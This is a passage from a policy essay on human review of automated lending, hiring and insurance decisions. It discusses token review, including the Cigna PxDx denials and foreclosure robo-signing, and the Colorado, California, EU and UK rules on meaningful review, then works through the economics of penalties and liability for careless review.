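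A larger experiment tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a discriminatory system, and others saw recommendations from one designed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases.

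The participants overrode the AI nearly half the time, but they rejected fair advice as often as discriminatory advice, so their overrides did not protect anyone from the system's bias. A regulator looking only at their override rate would have missed this and admired their independence. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices but left nationality bias in place. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

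Bias against a whole group is rarely visible in a single recommendation, so the result is stronger evidence for reviewing decisions in aggregate than for the view that reviewers never catch anything. It is weaker evidence about factual mistakes, such as the stranger's debt in the van owner's file, which an officer can find if she looks.

More recent work studies AI agents, which ask users to approve one step after another instead of a single recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues report that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. At a bank whose agents assemble loan files, human review could fail well before the final decision if an officer approves a dozen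 routine steps without reading them.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's claim reviews show what can happen when a firm designs its review process around getting a doctor's signature. The company's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. When a doctor bills for a test that does not match the patient's diagnosis, the system flags the claim and sends it to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, to sign the denial. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna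 doctor said that signing 50 at a time took "all of 10 seconds". Each month, the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The speed changed which claims Cigna denied. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests it made more sense to pay the bill. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review would probably have cost more than that. Once a signature took a second or so, these denials became profitable, and Cigna added the test.

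Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose insurance Cigna managed, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to detect one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

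Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews take place after treatment, so they never stop a patient from getting care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, the company's lawyers said that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and that medical directors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm", and *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a company statement that it does not run on AI. Whether the doctors really reviewed the claims depends less on the label than on how long they spent and what they looked at, and the two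 sides still disagree about both.

No court has settled those facts. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case, a stage when a judge mostly takes the patients' allegations as true. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge found that Cigna could not meet this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. But the judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients also lost their remaining claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases, and they had no evidence that it had.

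By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides asked the judge to give the patients until October 29 to file their request to represent a wider class of policyholders, and to allow further arguments on it until March 2027. The court scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

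### Signing foreclosure affidavits by hand

American mortgage companies had the same problem before any AI was involved. In many states, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home has to go to court, where it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who knows the facts. When the housing market collapsed after 2007, the companies needed enormous numbers of affidavits, and a few employees signed them all day. This practice became known as robo-signing.

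The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, who testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, which would have left about a minute for each if he had done nothing else at work. Lawyers exposed the practice largely by questioning witnesses under oath. In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a legal aid group in Maine, questioned Stephan on behalf of a homeowner named Nicolle Bradbury. Stephan said he checked the borrower's name, the figures and his own authority to sign, but did not read the rest of the affidavit. GMAC soon halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders suspended foreclosures while they reviewed their own paperwork.

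In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over false signatures and other abuses. The settlement required the companies to base sworn statements on personal knowledge and a review of the records, and barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

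Most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, and many of the claims Cigna denied may have fallen outside its coverage rules. Token review can go on longer when the decisions are correct, because the signature does no visible damage and nobody has a reason to ask about it. Judges had accepted these affidavits for years because they looked the same as honest ones. The practice at GMAC was exposed only after a lawyer questioned a signer, and the one at Cigna only after a spreadsheet leaked.

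### What token review saves the lender

Alder Bank could reach the same arrangement without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose its officers spend 30 seconds on each refusal, long enough to open the file and see that nothing is obviously missing. At $80 an hour, that costs $0.67. They catch 2% of the software's errors and never overturn a correct refusal. Effective review takes 15 minutes and has the effects assumed earlier:

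| | Token review | Effective review |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's time per file | $0.67 | $20.00 |
| False reversals per file | $0 | $9.60 |
| Cost to Alder per file | $0.67 | $29.60 |
| Wrong refusals corrected per year | 80 | 2,000 |
| Officers' hours per year | 833 | 25,000 |

Effective review costs Alder $28.93 more per file, of which $19.33 is for time and $9.60 comes from loans to people whom the software had correctly refused. With 100,000 refusals a year, that adds up to about $2.9 million. The bank would need about 14 full-time officers instead of part of one person's week. Applicants would avoid an additional $96 of harm per file, more than three times the added cost to Alder, but none of that benefit goes to the bank.

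Alder earns some profit on each good borrower its officers rescue. With effective review, they would rescue 1,920 more a year than with token review, so effective review would pay for itself if the bank made about $1,500 on each. That is a lot of profit to expect from a loan the size of the van owner's. Token review costs about $67,000 a year and produces the same signed record. A bank that has to show a regulator some human involvement has an obvious reason to choose token review, and a competitor that pays for effective review will have higher costs.

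### Whether better working conditions can fix it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed laws, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress that officials must remain free to depart from the algorithm, or call for "meaningful" human review. Green found that most of the research contradicts the assumption behind all these policies, that people can oversee algorithms reliably. As a result, if an agency can make a faulty algorithm acceptable by adding a reviewer, the policy makes the algorithm easier to adopt and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

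Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why one suits the decision. It would also have to give evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Under this approach, Alder would have to show beforehand that its officers catch errors, whereas at present someone has to show that they are rubber-stamping.

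One reply is that reviewers fail because of how firms organise their work, and that firms can change this. Much of the evidence in this section supports that. Cigna chose to issue scorecards, and Alder chose to make an override take 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues agree that present arrangements wear reviewers down. They want deployers to rotate people through the job, train them to recognise fatigue and make sure they keep practising the underlying work. They also want developers to build in pauses where judgment matters most.

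Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check how an AI had graded students' tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was, to understand how the AI reached its grades, and to talk to other reviewers. Alder could apply this by sending officers only the files with thin or conflicting records and telling them why each file was sent.

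Nobody in these studies has shown how much such changes raise the catch rate, which weakens the reply. Faas and colleagues collected participants' views and paper designs for a better screen, and Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper. A firm that believes in its new working conditions can use Green's test to measure whether reviewers find more errors under them. The second half of his proposal fits private firms less well. Voters can reasonably approve the software a welfare agency uses, but it is hard to imagine them doing so for every lender, so a regulator would probably have to approve it instead.

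His test could also block systems worth having. If Alder's software were wrong only 0.4% of the time, officers might not improve its decisions, so the bank might be unable to show that they did. If the bank were then barred from using the software, officers would decide alone and could well make more errors.

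## Writing a legal duty to review

Alder Bank saves about $2.9 million a year when its officers confirm refusals without examining them. A legislature can require proper review, but the law has to specify which decisions it covers, what triggers a review, what counts as one, when it takes place, who has to prove it happened and what the penalty is for a breach. If the law is vague on any of these points, Alder can continue its 30-second reviews.

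Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lawmakers introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The governor signed it on May 14.

### Which decisions the law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies when a firm turns someone down, takes something away, or offers terms so much worse that they amount to a refusal. The bill covers the van owner's loan, but not advertising, fraud prevention, or routine scheduling.

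The exemptions are larger than the list suggests. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on predictive models are treated as complying with this law in their insurance business. Most of the law also does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. These include health insurers, so the law would offer little help to a Colorado patient who received a denial like Cigna's.

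California's rules on automated decisions, written under its privacy law, also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households, and they leave out insurance and public benefits. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits.

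Both states define the covered decisions by sector, which is easy to write and easy for a firm to check. But this puts a small overdraft under the same duty as a mortgage. To avoid that, a drafter could add a minimum amount of money or a list of decisions that are hard to undo.

### How the word "solely" rewards a token reviewer

Many of the laws that Green surveyed restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and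 contest the result.

If Alder were a European bank and let its software refuse people by itself, it would have to meet these conditions. If it paid an officer $67,000 a year to press "confirm" 100,000 times, it could argue that none of them applied. The rule therefore encourages the bank to hire a reviewer without encouraging it to let her review anything. Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) calls this quasi-automation, in which a person serves as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic system, and finds versions of it in self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records and content moderation at Facebook.

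European courts have narrowed the gap. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had looked into each case, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than symbolic or explained their qualifications. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that argued it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

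These rulings help people who can afford to sue, or who have a union or campaign group behind them. The United Kingdom has put a similar idea into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The same articles loosened the law, because firms may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, hear their objections and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22D lets a minister define meaningful involvement by regulation, so a later government could tighten or weaken the test.

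California's rules have a more detailed test. They apply when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and Zweifel-Keegan sets out three conditions a firm's reviewer must meet for the firm to avoid them. She must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A firm can still escape its duties by adding a reviewer, but she has to do some work. None of the conditions sets a minimum time, so Alder could argue that a trained officer with full authority meets them by glancing at the score and one page of the bureau file.

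Colorado's law covers a system if a firm uses its output to make, guide or assist a decision, and if that output "materially influences" the result. The output must have been more than a minimal factor and must have affected the outcome. Having an officer at the end of the process does not exempt Alder from the law.

| Law | When the duty applies | What adding a reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests solely on automated processing | Takes the decision outside the article, unless a court finds her part symbolic |
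| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Nobody had meaningful involvement | Takes the decision outside if her involvement is meaningful |
| California privacy rules | The output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the decision outside if she meets the three conditions |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | The output materially influenced the decision | Nothing, unless the firm shows that the output hardly mattered |

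Technology companies object to how much this covers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) called Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's and warned that it could disrupt routine business and leave firms with conflicting rules in different states. The complaint about conflicting rules is fair. A lender in both states could employ a reviewer good enough to exempt it from California's rules and still owe every applicant in Colorado a notice and a chance of review. But the lower threshold also removes the reward for employing a token reviewer.

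### Proving that a score mattered

Nobody outside the bank can see whether a score swayed an officer, so Colorado needed a rule about proof. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) proposed two versions. In the first, an output would count as minimal only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". In the second, an output would count as minimal if it was not a substantial factor, so a firm could point to other information that had mattered much more.

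The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions for recruiters. The law presumes that an output mattered if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision. The firm can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, the expertise and the time reasonably necessary to do so. It can also show that she reached a different result from the software's. The list resembles the second August version, with time added.

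In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the rest of the review. If the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list, the employer has no rebuttal.

Under this rule, a line marked "confirmed" in Alder's case proves only that the officer saw the software's answer. To rebut the presumption, the bank needs evidence that a 30-second review does not produce, such as notes of a call to the applicant or a log showing that the officer had the debt records open for ten minutes. It makes sense for the bank to bear this burden, because it decides what its officers record.

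Business groups consider the presumption too broad. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to narrow the presumption to the wording of the statute. They have a good argument, because when Alder's software is wrong 4% of the time, officers who review with the care assumed earlier still confirm about 97% of its refusals. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of whether the score influenced them, yet the bank would have to document every file to prove that it did not. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, joined two consumer organisations, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, in calling for stronger rules, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the state's public hearing.

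The item about reaching a different result needs careful handling, because frequent overrides in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not protect anyone from the AI's bias. A bank that learns overrides look good in an investigation can also ask its officers to make more of them, and at Alder each wrong override costs $1,000. One of the two versions of the August notice listed better evidence, which was that the decision-maker had recorded her own judgment before she could see the output. Recording it first would also deal with anchoring, though it is the most expensive option for the bank.

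The rebuttal can leave a wrongly refused applicant without a right to appeal. Suppose the officer reads the van owner's bureau file carefully, believes the stranger's debt is hers, and refuses the loan. The bank can show that the officer independently reviewed substantial information, so the score may count as a minimal factor and the Colorado law may not apply. She would then lose her right under that law to appeal the mistaken refusal, though federal law would still entitle her to the reasons for it. A drafter could avoid this by letting proof of careful review protect the firm from a penalty while preserving the applicant's right to appeal.

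### What the reviewer has to do

Colorado's statute defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone the deployer designates, who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, be trained for the job, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output". Developers have to give deployers instructions for this review but can keep their source code and model weights secret.

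This is close to the definition of effective review given at the start, except that the statute does not mention time. The adopted rules mention time only in the evidence for rebutting the presumption. The words about defaulting to the output are the hardest to enforce, because an officer who considers the case and agrees with the software records the same decision as one who never considered it. Training and authority are easier to document, but a bank could give its officers plenty of both and still assign each of them 900 files a day.

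Under the adopted rules, Staney reports, AI "may not assist" in a review that a consumer has requested. This keeps the reviewer from taking her answer from a second system, but it also excludes useful tools. Physicians in the three trials described earlier did better with AI than without it, and software that compared the address on a disputed debt with the applicant's would help an officer find the problem the van owner had. A ban only on tools that recommend an outcome would still allow that kind of help.

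A law can also require evidence from another source. From July 2027, California's SB 947 requires employers that use automated systems in decisions such as discipline and dismissal to corroborate the software's output with other evidence. An inspector can check whether a file contains that evidence more easily than they can judge a reviewer's state of mind. But the drafter has to define what counts as other evidence. If a lender could corroborate a score with the bureau file that produced it, the stranger's debt that distorted the score would also count as evidence for it. The evidence should come from a source the software did not use, or from the person concerned.

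Several states specify the reviewer's profession. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues deny care as medically unnecessary. An AI tool may support the process but may not make the denial. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, also requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A rule about who signs would have changed nothing about Cigna's PxDx denials, because licensed doctors already signed them. Requiring individual review would at least have made signing them in batches plainly unlawful.

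The EU's AI Act divides the duty between the developer of a high-risk system and the company that deploys it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. But neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a European Alder could probably comply by having a supervisor monitor the refusals. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

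These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). We therefore don't know yet how deployers will meet them.

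### Before the letter or after it

Most of these laws give people human review only after the decision, and only if they ask. With some exceptions, California's rules require a firm to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result. Colorado gives people a review after an adverse outcome if they request one.

Reviewing refusals only on appeal attracts legislators because it costs less. On the earlier figures, Alder would pay $160,000 a year for officers' time on 2,000 appeals, against $2 million for review of every refusal, because people who never appeal would get no review.

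Under Colorado's deadlines, Alder has 30 days after the refusal to send the applicant a disclosure that explains the part the software played. If she asks for more information, Alder has 15 days to answer. If she asks for human review, it has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review. Even if she asks for review on the day the disclosure arrives, she could be without the van for 75 days.

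The content of the disclosure largely determines whether an applicant asks for review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required specific reasons, the applicant's score if it was one of those reasons, and, on request, the name of every data source. Saying that she fell short of the firm's internal standards would not have been enough. Lenders could include the required information in the notice federal law already makes them send.

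The draft also had a provision that especially suits the van owner. If a lender got a piece of personal data from someone else and had no documentation to support it, the applicant's word that it was wrong would be enough. Alder might answer that the bureau's file is documentation, so the drafter should say whether a third party's unsupported entry counts. Another provision would require firms to suspend an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. This helps someone whose benefits are about to stop, but suspending a refusal would not give the van owner a loan.

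In Colorado the right to review exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law firm Ogletree asks whether an employer with thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider all of them, and whether the answer changes if a résumé-sorting tool screened out only fifteen. The August draft tied a presumption about reasonableness to whether a decision concerned a "basic human need". In its comments, the securities industry's trade group wanted this term to cover food, shelter, clothing and medical care, but not lending (SIFMA, 2026). That line is hard to draw when, for example, someone needs a van for work.

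The phrase also gives firms a poor incentive if it refers to their own finances. An hour of review costs $80, which may be more than Alder earns on a small loan, and the bank could then call almost any review unreasonable. A better test would compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. On the earlier figures, each of Alder's appeal reviews costs $89 and prevents $250 of harm, so it would pass this test whatever the bank earns on the loan.

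### What firms did under earlier duties

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to commission an annual bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer that thinks its recruiters give the output less weight than this can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the firm can tell whether it is right.

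For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the rule. They call this uncertainty "null compliance."

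The city did little to resolve it. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Candidates rarely know that a tool has scored them, so a system that relies on their complaints will receive few. Local Law 144 requires bias audits rather than human review, but firms under a duty to review would reason about human involvement in much the same way. Colorado's presumption directly addresses that reasoning, since a firm whose recruiters see the scores can no longer assume that it is exempt.

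The US rule on train crews avoids the problem by setting a minimum number of people, which an inspector can check by looking into the cab. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued the rule in 2024, and it requires at least two crew members on most trains. A railroad that wants to run a new service with one person generally has to submit a risk assessment and get approval.

It is harder to show what the second person adds. The FRA first proposed such a rule in 2016, after an oil train left unattended by its one-person crew ran away and killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying it lacked the data to show that one-person crews were less safe. It later reversed that position, partly because of what a second person can do in an emergency, such as helping to secure a train or guiding rescuers. Crootof and colleagues call this role resilience,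 and it depends largely on physical presence. A staffing rule for banks would be as easy to inspect as the crew rule but much less useful, because a loan officer's presence in a building does not help the van owner.

### How large the penalty has to be

Effective review costs Alder $28.93 more per file than token review. If a token review carries a fine *F* and the chance that the authorities detect and penalise it is *q*, the bank saves money by reviewing properly only when

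*q·F* > $28.93.

SB 947's penalty is $500 per violation. If a lending law used the same penalty, *q* would be 28.93 / 500, or about 5.8%. A violation of Colorado's act counts as a deceptive trade practice, and the state's consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 for that.

| Fine per token review | Chance of a penalty needed | Penalised files per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (SB 947) | 5.8% | about 5,800 |
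| $1,500 (maximum under Local Law 144) | 1.9% | about 1,900 |
| $20,000 (maximum in Colorado) | 0.14% | about 145 |

Even a 5.8% chance would require about 1,450 hours of inspection a year for one bank, if an inspector spent 15 minutes on each of the 5,800 files. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming it would need an additional 0.4 of a position. That is roughly 830 hours in total to cover every deployer in the state.

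Inspectors don't need to read every file if the bank's own time logs show 30 seconds for each, so the relevant chance is the chance that they ask for the logs. A 5.8% yearly chance of an investigation that fined Alder for all 100,000 token reviews would have the same effect, though the fine would be $50 million. Colorado makes firms keep records for three years, so a yearly chance of about 1.9% would be enough if an investigation covered all three. But a judge might hesitate to impose a $150 million fine for unread loan files, and a bank that expected this would discount the threat.

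If the duty applies only to appeals, an hour's careful review costs Alder about $88 more than a token one, so a $500 fine deters only if the chance of a penalty is above 17.7%. Token reviews should be easier to detect on appeal, because the applicant has told the bank what is wrong and can see whether the reply deals with it. But in Colorado only the attorney general can enforce this law, so she can't sue under it herself. Claims for damages under other laws belong in the discussion of liability.

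Colorado's right to cure, which expires in 2030, weakens the penalty further. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the firm first gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. A bank that expects this could use token review until the notice came, keep $2.9 million for each year it waited, and pay no penalty. The attorney general may skip the notice if the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw wanted the rules to narrow this exception by clarifying that "knowing" and "repeated" refer to systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. Even then, the attorney general could skip the notice for a bank that set a target of 30 seconds a file.

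*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaced, and that enforcement has been suspended since, so no one can currently collect a fine. Staney wrote on December 3 that the suspension would last until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules were not yet final. SB 26-189 can therefore take effect on January 1 while enforcement is still suspended.

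Lenders have asked for more time. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, warned that firms might have two months or less to find qualified reviewers, train them and give them access to primary evidence (AFSA, 2026). Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules and complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The rules took effect six weeks after adoption. A bank can write a policy and add a "confirm" button in that time, but Alder would have to hire and train about 14 officers. Starting the disclosures on time but the review duty later would make firms less likely to build a token version of review first and then keep it.

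## Setting liability so that careful review pays

Under Colorado's new law, only the attorney general can act against Alder Bank for a careless review. Liability instead lets the van owner claim compensation herself, which gives the bank a reason to prevent mistakes even if no inspector visits. How strong that reason is depends mostly on how often people like her win and who pays when they do.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

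Under negligence, Alder pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. For Alder, effective review costs $28.93 more per file than token review and prevents another $96 of harm, so its 30-second reviews are negligent by this test. If the software were wrong only 0.4% of the time, careful review would prevent about $9.60 of harm at a cost of about $29, and the bank could skip it without being negligent.

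The applicant must also show that careful review would probably have prevented her wrong refusal. Token review at Alder leaves 3,920 wrong refusals a year, and effective review would have prevented 1,920 of them, or 49%. An applicant with no other evidence about her file would therefore narrowly lose. The van owner has a better case, because one phone call would have shown that the debt belonged to a stranger.

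Strict liability makes Alder pay even for errors that careful officers miss, so the bank will look for the cheapest way to reduce errors. That may be better software or cleaner bureau data instead of an officer's time. Strict liability therefore keeps a person in the decision only where the person makes it more accurate. The law must also define a wrong refusal, because a lender that sets its own criteria could tighten them until the refusal counts as correct.

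Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongdoing at work, usually even if its managers did nothing wrong. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, notes that the rule varies by country. A German firm is liable only if it was itself at fault, for example in supervising its staff, although the law presumes that it was. French law is stricter on firms. If software rejects an applicant and no employee was careless, ordinary vicarious liability may leave the applicant with no claim.

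A loan applicant may have no negligence claim against the lender. American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and many hold that a lender owes applicants no general duty of care. A legislature that wants liability to make lenders more careful would probably have to give applicants a right to sue. Patients are better placed because malpractice law already covers physical injury.

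### How much an uncaught error has to cost the bank

Expected liability is the amount a firm would pay for a harm multiplied by the probability that it has to pay. Over 100 files, effective review costs Alder $2,893 more than token review and catches 1.92 more errors. Under strict liability, it saves the bank money only if expected liability for each uncaught error is at least

$2,893 / 1.92 ≈ $1,507,

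or about 30% of the $5,000 harm. Any profit on the borrowers whom officers rescue would lower this figure.

At $1,507 the bank would prefer effective review to token review, but it would still want its officers to be too reluctant to overturn refusals. A wrong reversal costs the bank $1,000, so it would want officers to overturn a refusal only when the chance that the refusal was wrong exceeded 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,507), or about 40%. The threshold that minimises total harm is 17%, and the bank would choose it only if it expected to pay the full $5,000.

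Now suppose that 3% of wrongly refused applicants recover $5,000 each. Expected liability is only $150 per error, so damages would have to be about ten times the harm for careful review to pay. The 3% is invented, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial, and an appeal is much easier than a lawsuit.

| Share of wrongly refused applicants who recover | Damages needed per successful claim | Multiple of the harm |
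|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150,700 | 30 |
| 3% | $50,200 | 10 |
| 10% | $15,100 | 3 |
| 30% | $5,000 | 1 |

Damages many times larger than the harm are hard to get in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A total of ten times the harm would require punitive damages of nine times the compensation, which is close to that limit. Judges also tend to reserve punitive damages for worse conduct than skimming a file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual's lawsuit.

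It may be easier to help more people recover damages. Class actions combine claims too small to bring separately, and the law can require a lender that loses to pay the applicant's legal fees. Disclosures that name the source of the data help applicants discover the mistake. A law could also require Alder to pay a fixed sum whenever it reverses a refusal on appeal, though the bank would then have a reason to reject good appeals.

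### Whether the officer, the bank or the developer should pay

Alder's officer could not afford to pay for the errors she misses. At 32 files a day, she would see 1.28 wrong refusals on average and miss half of them, causing $3,200 of harm, five times what the bank spends on her day's work. If she were liable only for wrong refusals, she could avoid liability by approving everyone.

The choice between the bank and the developer is harder. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an operator who uses an AI system to decide whether to take a risky action. The action earns the operator *V*, but if circumstances are bad, it also does harm *H*, which is larger than *V*, to other people and costs the operator *d* in reputation. The operator can pay *k* to check the AI's recommendation, and the check exposes an unreliable recommendation with probability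 *m*. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but nobody else can see whether it has.

If the operator is liable, he checks whenever it is worth the cost to society, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the operator can pass on the cost of harm by following the AI. Suppose the operator bears a share *γ* of the harm and circumstances are bad with probability *q*. He stops checking favourable recommendations once the system's reliability exceeds

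(*A* − *k*) / (*A* − *k* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*), where *A* = *m*[*q*(*γH* + *d*) − *V*].

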